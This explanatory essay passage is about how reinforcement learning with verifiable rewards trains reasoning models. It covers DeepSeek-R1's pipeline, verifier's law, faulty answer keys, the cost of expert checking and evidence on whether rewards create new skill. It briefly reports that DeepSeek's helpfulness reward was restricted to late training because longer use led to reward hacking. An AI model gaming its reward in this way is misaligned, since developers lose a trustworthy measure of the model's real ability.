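The ratio $\rho_i$ is the updated model's probability of giving answer $y_i$, divided by that of the model that produced the answer. The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, so once a good answer has become $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely, there is no further gain from that batch. DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10, a very loose limit, in the first round of reinforcement learning for R1. The term $D_{\text{KL}}$ penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy,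 with a small weight $\beta$ of 0.001. The team replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could still move a long way over the whole run.

The advantage applies to the entire answer. If a solution contains a mistake but reaches the right number, training reinforces the mistake along with the rest of the solution.

### What the released model added back

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and neither reward discouraged this. The model was also weak at writing and open-ended questions, which its training hadn't covered. DeepSeek built the released model, R1, to fix these problems.

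R1's training began with a few thousand example solutions, which R1-Zero generated and the team filtered for correct answers and a readable format. Annotators then rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more of it to match, and people checked the results. The preprint describes the reason for the rewriting as mainly "product-driven", because users prefer reasoning that sounds like a person thinking aloud. So R1 did learn from worked solutions, but R1-Zero had found them and people had mostly changed the wording.

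DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on these examples and ran reinforcement learning again, this time adding a reward for staying in one language. The reward made the output more readable but slightly lowered performance in a separate test on a smaller model. DeepSeek used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 correct solutions and combined them with about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other tasks. After fine-tuning the base model on this larger set, it ran a last round of reinforcement learning that included rewards for helpfulness and safety.

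| Stage | AIME 2024 (%) | Chinese olympiad 2024 (%) | Codeforces programming rating | Following instructions, IF-Eval (%) | Open-ended requests, AlpacaEval 2.0 (% of comparisons won) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 1,444 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Base model after the first examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 1,534 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 1,687 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
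| Base model after 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 1,746 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 2,029 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Guo and colleagues describe the second row as a partial loss of reasoning ability compared with R1-Zero, and attribute it to the small number of examples. But DeepSeek trained that model from the base model, which scored 15.6% on the AIME, and a few thousand edited solutions raised that to 59%. Traces look like a very efficient way to pass on a skill once some system has it, and that system can be another model.

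R1's final round of training raised its AlpacaEval score by more than 25 points but barely changed its mathematics scores. The helpfulness reward mostly made R1's answers closer to what users like. To train the helpfulness judge, DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs of answers and had its own model DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, choose the better answer in each pair. It used the helpfulness and safety rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests.

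Guo and colleagues say they relied on human annotation and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning for tasks without a reliable reward signal, such as writing. DeepSeek therefore dropped human-written solutions only for tasks where it had a verifier.

### Verifier's law

Guo and colleagues expect machines trained this way to surpass people at any task that a verifier can evaluate effectively, however complex it is for humans. Wei makes a similar prediction in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. His law holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. R1-Zero's mathematics questions do well on the five properties he lists:

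| Property | R1-Zero's mathematics questions |
|---|---|
| Agreement on what a good solution is | Yes, if the reference answer is right |
| Fast checks | Yes |
| Many checks at once | Yes |
| A score that follows quality closely | Mostly, though bad reasoning can reach a right answer |
| Solutions that can be ranked | Only by averaging many right-or-wrong results |

According to Wei, these properties let a neural network take many training steps with a lot of information in each. His favourite example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes and tests solutions. It can tackle problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 smaller ones of equal size. Every proposed packing gets a precise score within moments, and the method doesn't need to work on any other problem. Wei predicts that any solvable problem with all five properties will be solved "in the next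 few years".

He supports the law by pointing out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. These results show that AI tends to solve verifiable tasks, but they support the law less than they seem to. He also says that a benchmark rarely becomes popular unless it has the first four properties, so the benchmarks include few unverifiable tasks for comparison.

A better comparison is between R1's own results in software engineering and mathematics. Software engineering tasks have tests, but these took so long to run that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on the tasks. R1 scored 49.2% on a benchmark of real software bugs, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, while its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, was about double V3's. This is roughly what the law predicts for a task that lacks the second property.

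"Possible to solve" is also an important condition. Anyone with a computer can check the prime factors of a 600-digit number by multiplying them, but a model that guesses at them will practically never be right. All its rewards will be zero, so GRPO will have no signal to improve it. Averaging the rewards doesn't help, since the average is zero too. For problems like this, the fifth property, which most benchmarks lack, may matter more than the other four.

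### When the answer key is wrong

By late 2026, AI agents had reached expert level at one kind of work much harder than the AIME. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one without AI in about a day or less. Most involve applying known techniques to a new case, such as adapting a five-dimensional black-hole calculation to four dimensions. A physicist who worked on the original calculation needed about a day to adapt it, and *TheoPhysEval* estimates that other experts would have needed several.

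OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and a computer, solved 49 of the 50 problems for an average of under $3 each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Three other agents solved between 21 and 34, and some of their errors would have been obvious to a specialist. For example, two of these agents used the five-dimensional formulas in the four-dimensional problem. Each agent had only one run, so small differences between scores mean little.

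Without web access, Astra and Opus each solved 46 problems. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorized much of the physics literature, since some problems use notation that a person would have to look up. This fits the view that human text remains essential. The results are weaker evidence about commissioned solutions, because the study tested finished products and not their training data.

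Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. They then went back to the experts who had contributed those problems. In each case the expert's solution contained a subtle error, and the expert's corrected solution showed that Astra's answer was right.

A faulty answer key makes a good system look worse than it is on a test. If five of 50 reference answers are wrong, an agent that makes no mistakes scores 90%, and an agent that shares the experts' mistakes scores higher. A faulty key can do more damage in training. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, gets the true answer six times, and twice makes the same mistake as the expert who wrote the key. GRPO gives the two wrong answers an advantage of +1.73 and the six right ones −0.58, so training pushes the model towards the expert's error. If no attempt matches the faulty key,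 the model learns nothing from that question. The most harmful errors are therefore those that people and models are both likely to make, such as dropping a factor of two.

Expert-written answer keys are still usable, but they need auditing, and strong models can help by finding likely errors. A developer could flag every question on which several good models give the same answer and it differs from the key. An expert would then settle each disagreement, which should often take less time than writing a solution from scratch. This method can't find errors that the models share with the key. Chandra and colleagues already suggest that readers who want a full solution to one of their problems should get it from a capable model.

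A correct answer key also requires a precise question. The researchers added numerical values to many problems so that a program could grade the answers. After the final runs, they found that two problems didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so they had to accept more than one answer. The only problem Astra failed was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve. The problem had no unique answer, and the contributor's own solution stretched the usual meaning of "differential equation". Chandra and colleagues kept it because physicists often have to work out a cause from imperfect data.

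They also stress that a checkable calculation appears late in research. Someone first has to construct a theory, choose a question worth asking about it and turn that question into a calculation. In their experience, which they admit they can't quantify, current agents are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first one proves too hard. When asked for new problems, agents tended to dwell on details that physicists would find uninteresting.

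## The case that expert judgment remains necessary

People who think expert judgment is still necessary usually accept that verifiable rewards have worked in mathematics and programming. They doubt that the same method can work in law, medicine, finance or writing, where it often takes an expert to recognize a good answer.

### Someone has to define success

Reinforcement learning makes a model better at whatever the reward measures, so someone has to decide what to measure. In the podcast episode *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, argued that deciding that will be the last job left to people, even if AI does all the technical work. 张 reports in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* that Schulman added that the later stages of training need large teams because people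 have to judge how a model should behave in countless situations.

Suppose a developer wants to train a model to advise family businesses on tax. If the reward is the amount of tax saved, the model will probably learn to recommend aggressive schemes, because the tax authority will challenge only some of them, often years later. The developer could subtract the expected penalties, but someone would have to estimate them and decide how much risk a client should take. Silver and Sutton would ask the client whether the advice helped. But people hire tax lawyers because they can't judge such advice themselves, and a client may be delighted with a plan that later fails an audit. These problems may have solutions, but finding them takes someone who knows tax law.

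Cindy Wu made a more general version of this argument on X, in response to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, who expects AI to automate AI research soon. Wu wrote that most of the work of building general AI is "converting fuzzy concepts to formalized objects you can climb without gaming". In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replied that AI research already has good measures of success, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game and how many open mathematics problems it solves.

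Patel also argued that better training data comes mostly from machine-learning researchers, who don't need to be experts in anything else. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models on different combinations of each year's public datasets and model designs. It found that better data made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Patel says the data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering text and generating synthetic text.

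This is a good answer for AI research, but it doesn't help much with tax law. Patel and Han studied only pre-training, and they tested the models mostly on multiple-choice questions, which come with answer keys. A model that learned video games very quickly would still need a way to find out whether a family should put its business into a trust.

Schulman's argument doesn't establish how much expert work it takes to define success. If a few lawyers could write criteria that work for millions of answers, a developer would still need experts, but not many.

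### When checking costs more than doing

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human checking will become the scarce input as AI gets cheaper. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) They give each task $i$ two costs. The cost of automating it is

$$c_A(i) = \frac{\mathcal{H}_i}{K_C\,(A + K_{IP})}$$

where $\mathcal{H}_i$ is larger for tasks that depend on many variables that are hard to measure, $K_C$ is computing power, $A$ is public knowledge and $K_{IP}$ is private knowledge, such as a firm's case files. Doubling the computing power halves this cost.

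The cost of having a person verify the result is

$$c_H(i) = w(S_{nm})\,\frac{t_{fb}(i)}{S_{nm}}$$

Here $t_{fb}$ is the time it takes to find out whether the work was good, $S_{nm}$ is the checker's experience, and $w$ is the wage paid for that experience. The delay can range from milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches to years for a bad investment. A long delay makes checking expensive even if reading the work takes only an hour, because the person who approved the work remains responsible for it until the result is known.

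More experienced experts check work faster, but they also charge more per hour. If a law firm partner takes half as long as an associate but charges three times as much per hour, the partner's check costs 1.5 times as much.

Computing power appears only in the first equation. As it grows, automating every task gets cheaper, while the cost of human checking stays where it was. A firm automates a task when $c_A$ is below the wage it would otherwise pay. It can afford to check the work when $c_H$ is below $B$, the most that a check is worth to it. These two thresholds produce four zones, and a tax practice might contain all of them:

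| Zone | Automating | Checking | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Cheap | Affordable | Calculating the tax due on a return |
| Runaway Risk Zone | Cheap | Too expensive | Advising a family on how to restructure its business |
| Human Artisan Zone | Too expensive | Affordable | Persuading a nervous client to hand over missing records |
| Pure Tacit Zone | Too expensive | Too expensive | Helping siblings settle who should run the business |

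Catalini and colleagues worry most about the Runaway Risk Zone. In this zone, a firm saves money as soon as it uses AI, but the mistakes appear later and other people may bear part of the cost. The researchers expect many firms to use AI without adequate checks.

One proposed measure of the danger is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to check. This number can be misleading. Suppose 20% of tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to check (the Runaway Risk Zone), and another 20% are affordable to check but expensive to automate (the Human Artisan Zone). The measure is then zero, even though a fifth of all tasks are risky.

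Catalini and colleagues argue that an AI checker, though it would get cheaper as computing power grew, is likely to share the blind spots of the AI it checks, especially if both learned from the same data. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on how often the two make the same mistakes, and they assume that this problem is severe without measuring it. *TheoPhysEval* provides a partial counterexample, since a model's answers to its physics problems led experts to find errors in their own solutions, although the experts still had to decide which answers were right.

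The model also counts any check that software can perform, such as a unit test, as automated work, so it is partly true by definition that the remaining checks need people. Even so, the equations show why cheaper AI could increase the demand for experts, because a firm that produces a hundred times as many tax opinions has a hundred times as many to check.

Catalini and colleagues also fear that the supply of experts will shrink, because juniors learn to judge work by doing the routine tasks that firms are now automating. Meanwhile, senior experts who correct an AI's work produce training data that helps automate their own jobs.

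### The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks

The case for experts is compatible with a high opinion of AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones.

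Kapoor and colleagues chart how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society against how seriously they take obstacles outside the technology, such as regulation and the pace at which organizations change. They place themselves high on both scales. People who expect superintelligence to remove these obstacles are high only on the first scale, while those who want to protect existing professions and institutions from AI are high only on the second.

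The researchers' evidence for the chasm includes a test in which AI agents wrote research papers and expert reviewers rejected them. No program could have marked those papers right or wrong, so the researchers needed experts even to find out how good the agents were. Developers training agents to write better papers would face the same difficulty.

One round of tests can show a gap but not whether it is growing, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to run more. The result also doesn't show that more expert data would close the gap. Agents might improve through better learning methods, or through skills they acquire on verifiable tasks.

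Kapoor and colleagues also think present forms of checking could change. They accept that clinical trials may slow the use of AI-discovered drugs, but they want people to ask how trials could become faster. The same question applies to expert judgment. If the tax authority ruled on more plans in advance, developers could train a model on those rulings instead of waiting years for audits, although officials would then be supplying the expertise.

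The economist Daron Acemoglu used a similar distinction to estimate AI's effect on productivity. According to Catalini and colleagues, he put the gain at no more than 0.66% over ten years, and below 0.53% after allowing for tasks that depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success. He reached the lower figure by assuming that AI will have trouble learning these tasks, so the figure isn't separate evidence that AI will struggle with them.

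### What laboratories buy from experts

AI developers are spending a lot of money on expert work. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, recruits professionals to train and test models. In July 2026 *The Information* reported, citing a financial document, that Mercor's revenue in the first half of the year was $614 million, more than in all of 2025. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) adds from the same report that about 91% of the revenue came from developers of foundation models, the large general models on which other products run, and that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. That works out to roughly $560 million from developers and $410 million for contractors.

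Mercor itself has given a higher revenue figure. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, said that annualized revenue had passed $2 billion in June (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). Annualized revenue usually means one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so June's revenue would be about $167 million, compared with an average of $102 million a month for the first half. Mercor's headline revenue is gross, so it includes the money Mercor passes on to contractors (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*).

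PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report, lists advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. These rates probably aren't typical. Mercor says it pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, and The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) gives their number as 30,000. That averages about $133 a day each, which an attorney at the top rate would earn in 20 minutes. Most contractors must work short hours, earn much less than the top rates, or both.

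Developers buy several kinds of work:

| What developers buy | Example | What experts supply |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with worked answers | A doctor writes a difficult case and explains the diagnosis | Tasks and traces |
| Ratings and critiques | A contractor reads a ChatGPT response and says what is wrong with it | Judgments |
| Evaluations, often with rubrics | A lawyer sets out what a good contract review must include | Tasks and judgments |
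| Practice environments | Engineers copy a company's software so that an agent can practice using it | Tasks and checks |

The revenue figures don't separate spending on expert judgments from spending on worked answers. The distinction matters because a laboratory could stop buying worked answers and still need experts to grade.

Experts' hourly rates help explain why developers want to use each judgment many times. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during training. If a lawyer spent 15 minutes grading each attempt at $400 an hour, the bill would be about $530 million, almost as much as Mercor's revenue from all model developers in half a year. It is much cheaper to have lawyers write a rubric and have a model use it to grade the attempts.

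Companies that pay for expert judgment may not get it. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to contractors who work on OpenAI's models, in projects that can involve more than ten thousand people. The rules prohibit them from using AI, but some do, and other contractors are employed to catch them. One contractor who had trained models for various companies admitted to sometimes choosing the worst answer on purpose. Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, said its experts' judgment was "essential to the ongoing advancement of AI", though it has an obvious interest in saying so. But the ban on AI suggests that buyers want something from these people that they can't get from another model.

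### What the spending shows

Patel (2025) argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that spending on this kind of training shows that models don't learn on the job as people do. A new employee can pick up a company's software and habits at work. If models could soon do the same, it would be pointless to teach them in advance how to build a financial model in Excel. Laboratories pay for such teaching, so they apparently expect models to keep needing it. Patel added that laboratories wouldn't need to teach a model to make a consultant's slides if they only wanted it to automate AI research.

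Patel gives the example of a biologist who had to decide whether dots on a slide were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because it wouldn't be worth building a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. People are valuable because they can learn such things from a short explanation and some practice.

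If Patel is right, developers will need to buy a lot of expert data, but the data will never cover everything a job requires. No outside contractor, for instance, can prepare examples for every laboratory's slides.

Laboratories' spending on expert data doesn't prove that the data is necessary. A laboratory has reason to buy it whenever it is faster or cheaper than the alternatives, even if the laboratory could eventually manage without it. DeepMind, for example, started AlphaGo Master on human games, which turned out to be unnecessary.

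Another possibility is that developers are mainly paying to build verifiers. Many later models can use the same answer key or set of software tests, so spending might fall once the main professions have verifiers. Patel considers a similar reply, that teaching a skill once during training is more efficient than having models learn it again for every user. He accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, but thinks most jobs depend on knowledge specific to a company. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, makes the same point while advertising Mercor's custom evaluations, which test a model against a particular company's standards.

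Mercor's growth fits either explanation. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States, all with work on which nobody has yet evaluated AI, so even a one-time job could take years. Telling the explanations apart requires knowing whether laboratories keep buying data in fields they have already covered. There is some reason to expect that they will, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from questions it always gets right, so it needs harder ones as it improves. This is one way that demand for specialized knowledge could grow as models improve, as Foody claims it does, at least until models can write and check the harder questions themselves.

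Buyers and suppliers are also becoming more interested in simulated environments. 茄子 reports that some researchers expect these to replace human feedback in certain cases. In July Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practice in. Mercor still says experts are irreplaceable in complex, high-stakes fields such as law.

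Mercor's forecasts are consistent with a shift towards products that need less human labor. It expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. Contractors could then receive at most 44% of revenue, compared with about two thirds now. But Mercor might also raise its margin by paying people less, and companies tend to give investors optimistic forecasts.

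An environment can reduce expert work without eliminating it. A copy of an accounting program can show that an agent entered an expense and submitted the form. An expert still has to determine whether the expense was deductible under tax law and build that answer into the environment, but only has to do this once.

In December 2025, Patel thought it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn could work out how to build AGI. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He still thinks current models learn poorly and are worse than people at almost everything. But their progress in mathematics persuaded him that they will soon automate AI research, which, like mathematics, has many verifiable measures of success, and that this will produce much better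 learners.

Such a learner might pick up tax law the way a junior lawyer does, with far fewer prepared examples. But junior lawyers learn partly from partners who correct their drafts, and an AI that learned on the job might need the same corrections, at least at first. Experts would then supply their judgment at work instead of selling it to laboratories in advance.

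## Whether reasoning ability comes from human text or from the reward

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned competition mathematics without training on commissioned solutions, but its base model had already been trained on a great deal of human mathematics. The reward may have created new skill, or only selected good reasoning habits that the model had learned from human text. If rewards can create skill, a model with a good verifier could eventually surpass human knowledge, but if they only select it, human writing limits what the model can learn.

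### Counting attempts

Researchers usually investigate this by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time looks incapable on a single attempt, but in 256 attempts it has about a 99% chance ($1-0.98^{256}$) of finding at least one correct answer. If training then makes it succeed on the first attempt, it has become more reliable at something it could already do.

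A model's average score can rise while the range of problems it can solve shrinks. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves one 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time. Training raises the 30% to 90% but lowers the 2% to 0.01%. The average scores are then:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
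| 256 | 99.7% | 51% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics models came from Meta's Llama family and Alibaba's Qwen family, and the largest had 32 billion parameters. Both versions of each model received the same prompt, without worked examples.

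The trained models did better than the base models on a single attempt, but after tens or hundreds of attempts the base models overtook them on all the mathematics benchmarks. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts. In Yue and colleagues' own training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

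Some of the base models' successes could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME questions that the base model had solved. Leaving out one ambiguous case, they found at least one valid solution for five of six questions. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess almost never passes a full set of tests.

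Yue and colleagues also found that the base model was already likely to write the trained model's solutions, though they tested this on only two problems. They concluded that current RLVR doesn't produce fundamentally new reasoning, but left open whether much more training would change this.

### Training for longer

Nvidia's ProRL project tried longer training, using GRPO with several changes meant to keep the model exploring. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ProRL team found the method extended a model's abilities on tasks where it had started out weak, specifically a set of two-dimensional letter puzzles. But the starting model had already trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, so ProRL didn't test learning without traces.

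Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, retested ProRL's models with thousands of attempts per question. Several of these researchers work at Nvidia. For the later of two ProRL models, they counted the questions that each version solved at least once:

| Which version solved the question | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Both | 2,388 |
| Only the trained model | 48 |
| Only the starting model | 175 |
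| Neither | 793 |

Chance would produce some gains and losses, since either version might solve a question it rarely solves, but it is unlikely to produce almost four times as many losses as gains. Of the 48 newly solved questions, 39 were outside mathematics.

Training still made the model much more useful. An earlier ProRL model solved 96% of hard graph-coloring puzzles on its first attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, though both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three kinds of puzzle, the ProRL model still outperformed the starting model at the largest number of attempts shown.

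On the 2024 AIME, the starting model solved 93.3% of the questions when given 8,192 attempts at each, and the earlier ProRL model solved 83.3%. I give this result little weight, because 8,192 random guesses at an AIME answer would almost certainly include the right one.

### Building new skills from old ones

Yuan, Chen and colleagues object in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that results like these hold only on tasks where the base model already does well when given many attempts. They designed an artificial task in which a model must predict what a function does to a string of letters. The model first learned the individual functions through ordinary next-token training. Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions then taught it to handle pairs it had never seen, as well as longer chains, while next-token training on the same data didn't. When the reinforcement learning covered only single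 functions, the model got better at those but still couldn't combine them.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, found that training on single steps can be enough to improve performance on longer problems. They trained models on one-step problems in unfamiliar algebraic systems and tested them on problems with two to five steps. They attribute the improvement to small gains on each step, which multiply over several steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes a five-step problem with probability $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the probability becomes $0.7^5$, or about 17%.

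Wang and colleagues call this a new capability because they count a problem as beyond a model when its success rate is below about 2.3%. But the untrained model's success rate of 0.24% per attempt would give it a 91% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,000 attempts. Part of the dispute is therefore about how low a success rate must be before a model counts as unable to solve a problem.

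Other experiments found that combining skills is harder. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained separately on two mathematical skills usually failed at problems that needed both. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped a model progress from two-part problems to longer chains, but only if the model had first trained on some two-part examples. Differences between the starting models may explain much of the difference in results, since a model that can already chain steps together benefits more from improving at each step.

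The strongest evidence for new skill comes from Sun and colleagues, who invented a programming language based on a puzzle game about sorting robots. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters never succeeded in 128 attempts per puzzle. Training with a pass-or-fail reward didn't help, because every attempt scored zero. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, before switching back to pass-or-fail. For about 450 more steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, but then its success rate jumped to nearly 100%.

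The model learned this skill without being shown a solution, so it did not need expert traces. Training still required informative tests and a base model that could already write programs. The models in the study also remained poor at problems that required a completely different kind of strategy.

The 2026 conference paper *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reached a similar result with a model whose entire training set was known. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adds that such gains occur only if pre-training leaves room for improvement and the practice problems are difficult but still within the model's reach.

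*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) examined where the improvement occurs within an answer. Reinforcement learning had raised a small Qwen model's single-attempt score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers let the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's first-choice token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of tokens, raised the score to 18.4%, about 90% of the full improvement. Just making the base model start its answers with "Alright" produced 35% of the improvement.

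This is weak evidence that training adds very little, because 4% of a typical answer is about 250 choices, and each one affects everything the model writes afterwards. The combined system solved 67.5% of the problems in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, so better choices don't have to come with a narrower range.

Most of these findings are compatible. On familiar mathematics, standard RLVR mainly makes a model more reliable, though the model often loses some rare solutions. On artificial tasks, it can teach a model procedures that the base model practically never produces, as long as the model has the component skills and some early successes to learn from. These experiments used fairly small models, so it is unclear how far the results apply to the largest commercial training runs.

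### Habits that a model brings to training

If reinforcement learning builds on what a model already does, models that start with different behaviors should respond differently to the same training. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as $(30-25+3)\times4$.

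In one experiment, a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with about 3 billion parameters, received identical training. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%. Even before training, Qwen checked its work, abandoned failing approaches, set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits, written by another language model, and repeated the reinforcement learning. This time Llama matched Qwen. It did just as well when all the example solutions were wrong, provided they showed the same habits. Examples filled with meaningless placeholder text left it at about 30–35%, so longer answers alone didn't explain the improvement.

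For this game, a trace was useful for how it approached the problem, and whether its answer was right hardly mattered. That may not hold in a field like tax law, where a wrong example could teach a false rule. Gandhi and colleagues also got Llama to match Qwen by training it further on mathematical web pages selected and processed to emphasize these habits. This suggests that ordinary text can supply the habits, though the experiment covered only one game and small models.

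### When random rewards work

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the correct reward with various bad ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems:

| What training rewarded | Improvement on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching a wrong label | 24.1 |
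| Random answers, chosen by coin toss | 21.4 |
| Answers in the required format | 13.8 |

A reward assigned by coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so the 21-point gain must have come from something the model already had. Llama models and OLMo, an openly documented model family, mostly gained little from such rewards or got worse.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping rule. Suppose a model gives a token a 90% chance, and the rule stops rewarding changes beyond 20% in either direction. The token's probability can rise by at most 11%, to 100%, so the upper limit never applies. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally often, but the lower limit blocks some of the downward pushes, so behavior that was already likely can become more likely.

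One such habit was writing Python code in its answers, even though the model couldn't run it. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. During training, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%. If those accuracies had stayed the same, even using code in every answer would have added only about 11 points, so the increase in code explains at most about half of the gain from random rewards.

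Memorization may explain some of the rest. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could complete the text of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. On a benchmark without this memorization problem, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also argues that a mismatched prompt format probably made the Qwen model look weaker before training than it was. The review describes the explanation as unsettled, partly because the studies used different prompts and models.

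These results are a good reason to distrust RLVR claims based on Qwen models and old benchmarks, but they don't show that correct rewards are useless. On the 2025 AIME, which was newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

### How much a reward can teach

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by Toby Ord published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that rewards contain too little information to teach a wide range of skills. In pre-training, a model learns from every token. Ord estimates that each one supplies up to 16 bits of information at first and about 3 bits later, when the model can predict most of the text. A pass-or-fail reward arrives only once per attempt, and supplies on average

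$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where $p$ is the chance of success. This is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, but only 0.14 bits when it succeeds 2% of the time. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore supplies at most 0.0001 bits per token, and a task that takes a million tokens supplies a hundredth of that.

Even at a full bit each, R1-Zero's 5.3 million correctness rewards would contain about 660 kilobytes of information, roughly the size of a novel in plain text. At 3 bits per token, the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train its base model would contain about 8 million times as much. AlphaGo Zero had less of a shortage of information because its network learned from a search-generated target for every move as well as from the final result.

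Ord acknowledges that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, that partial credit can supply more information, and that some bits are much more useful than others. He expects reinforcement learning to produce great skill at the tasks developers choose, but less of the breadth that came from pre-training.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that a reward supplies only a few bits, but they all concern success at the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to it. This would explain why reinforcement learning can produce large improvements in as few as ten steps, and why fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers works less well even though it supplies information at every token.

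But the essay agrees with Ord that a few bits can't teach a model language from scratch. They are enough only when the base model is already close to the desired behavior. Developers therefore often add a stage of "mid-training" on text that resembles the target tasks, so that the model succeeds often enough for rewards to help. This defense of reinforcement learning therefore makes human text more important.

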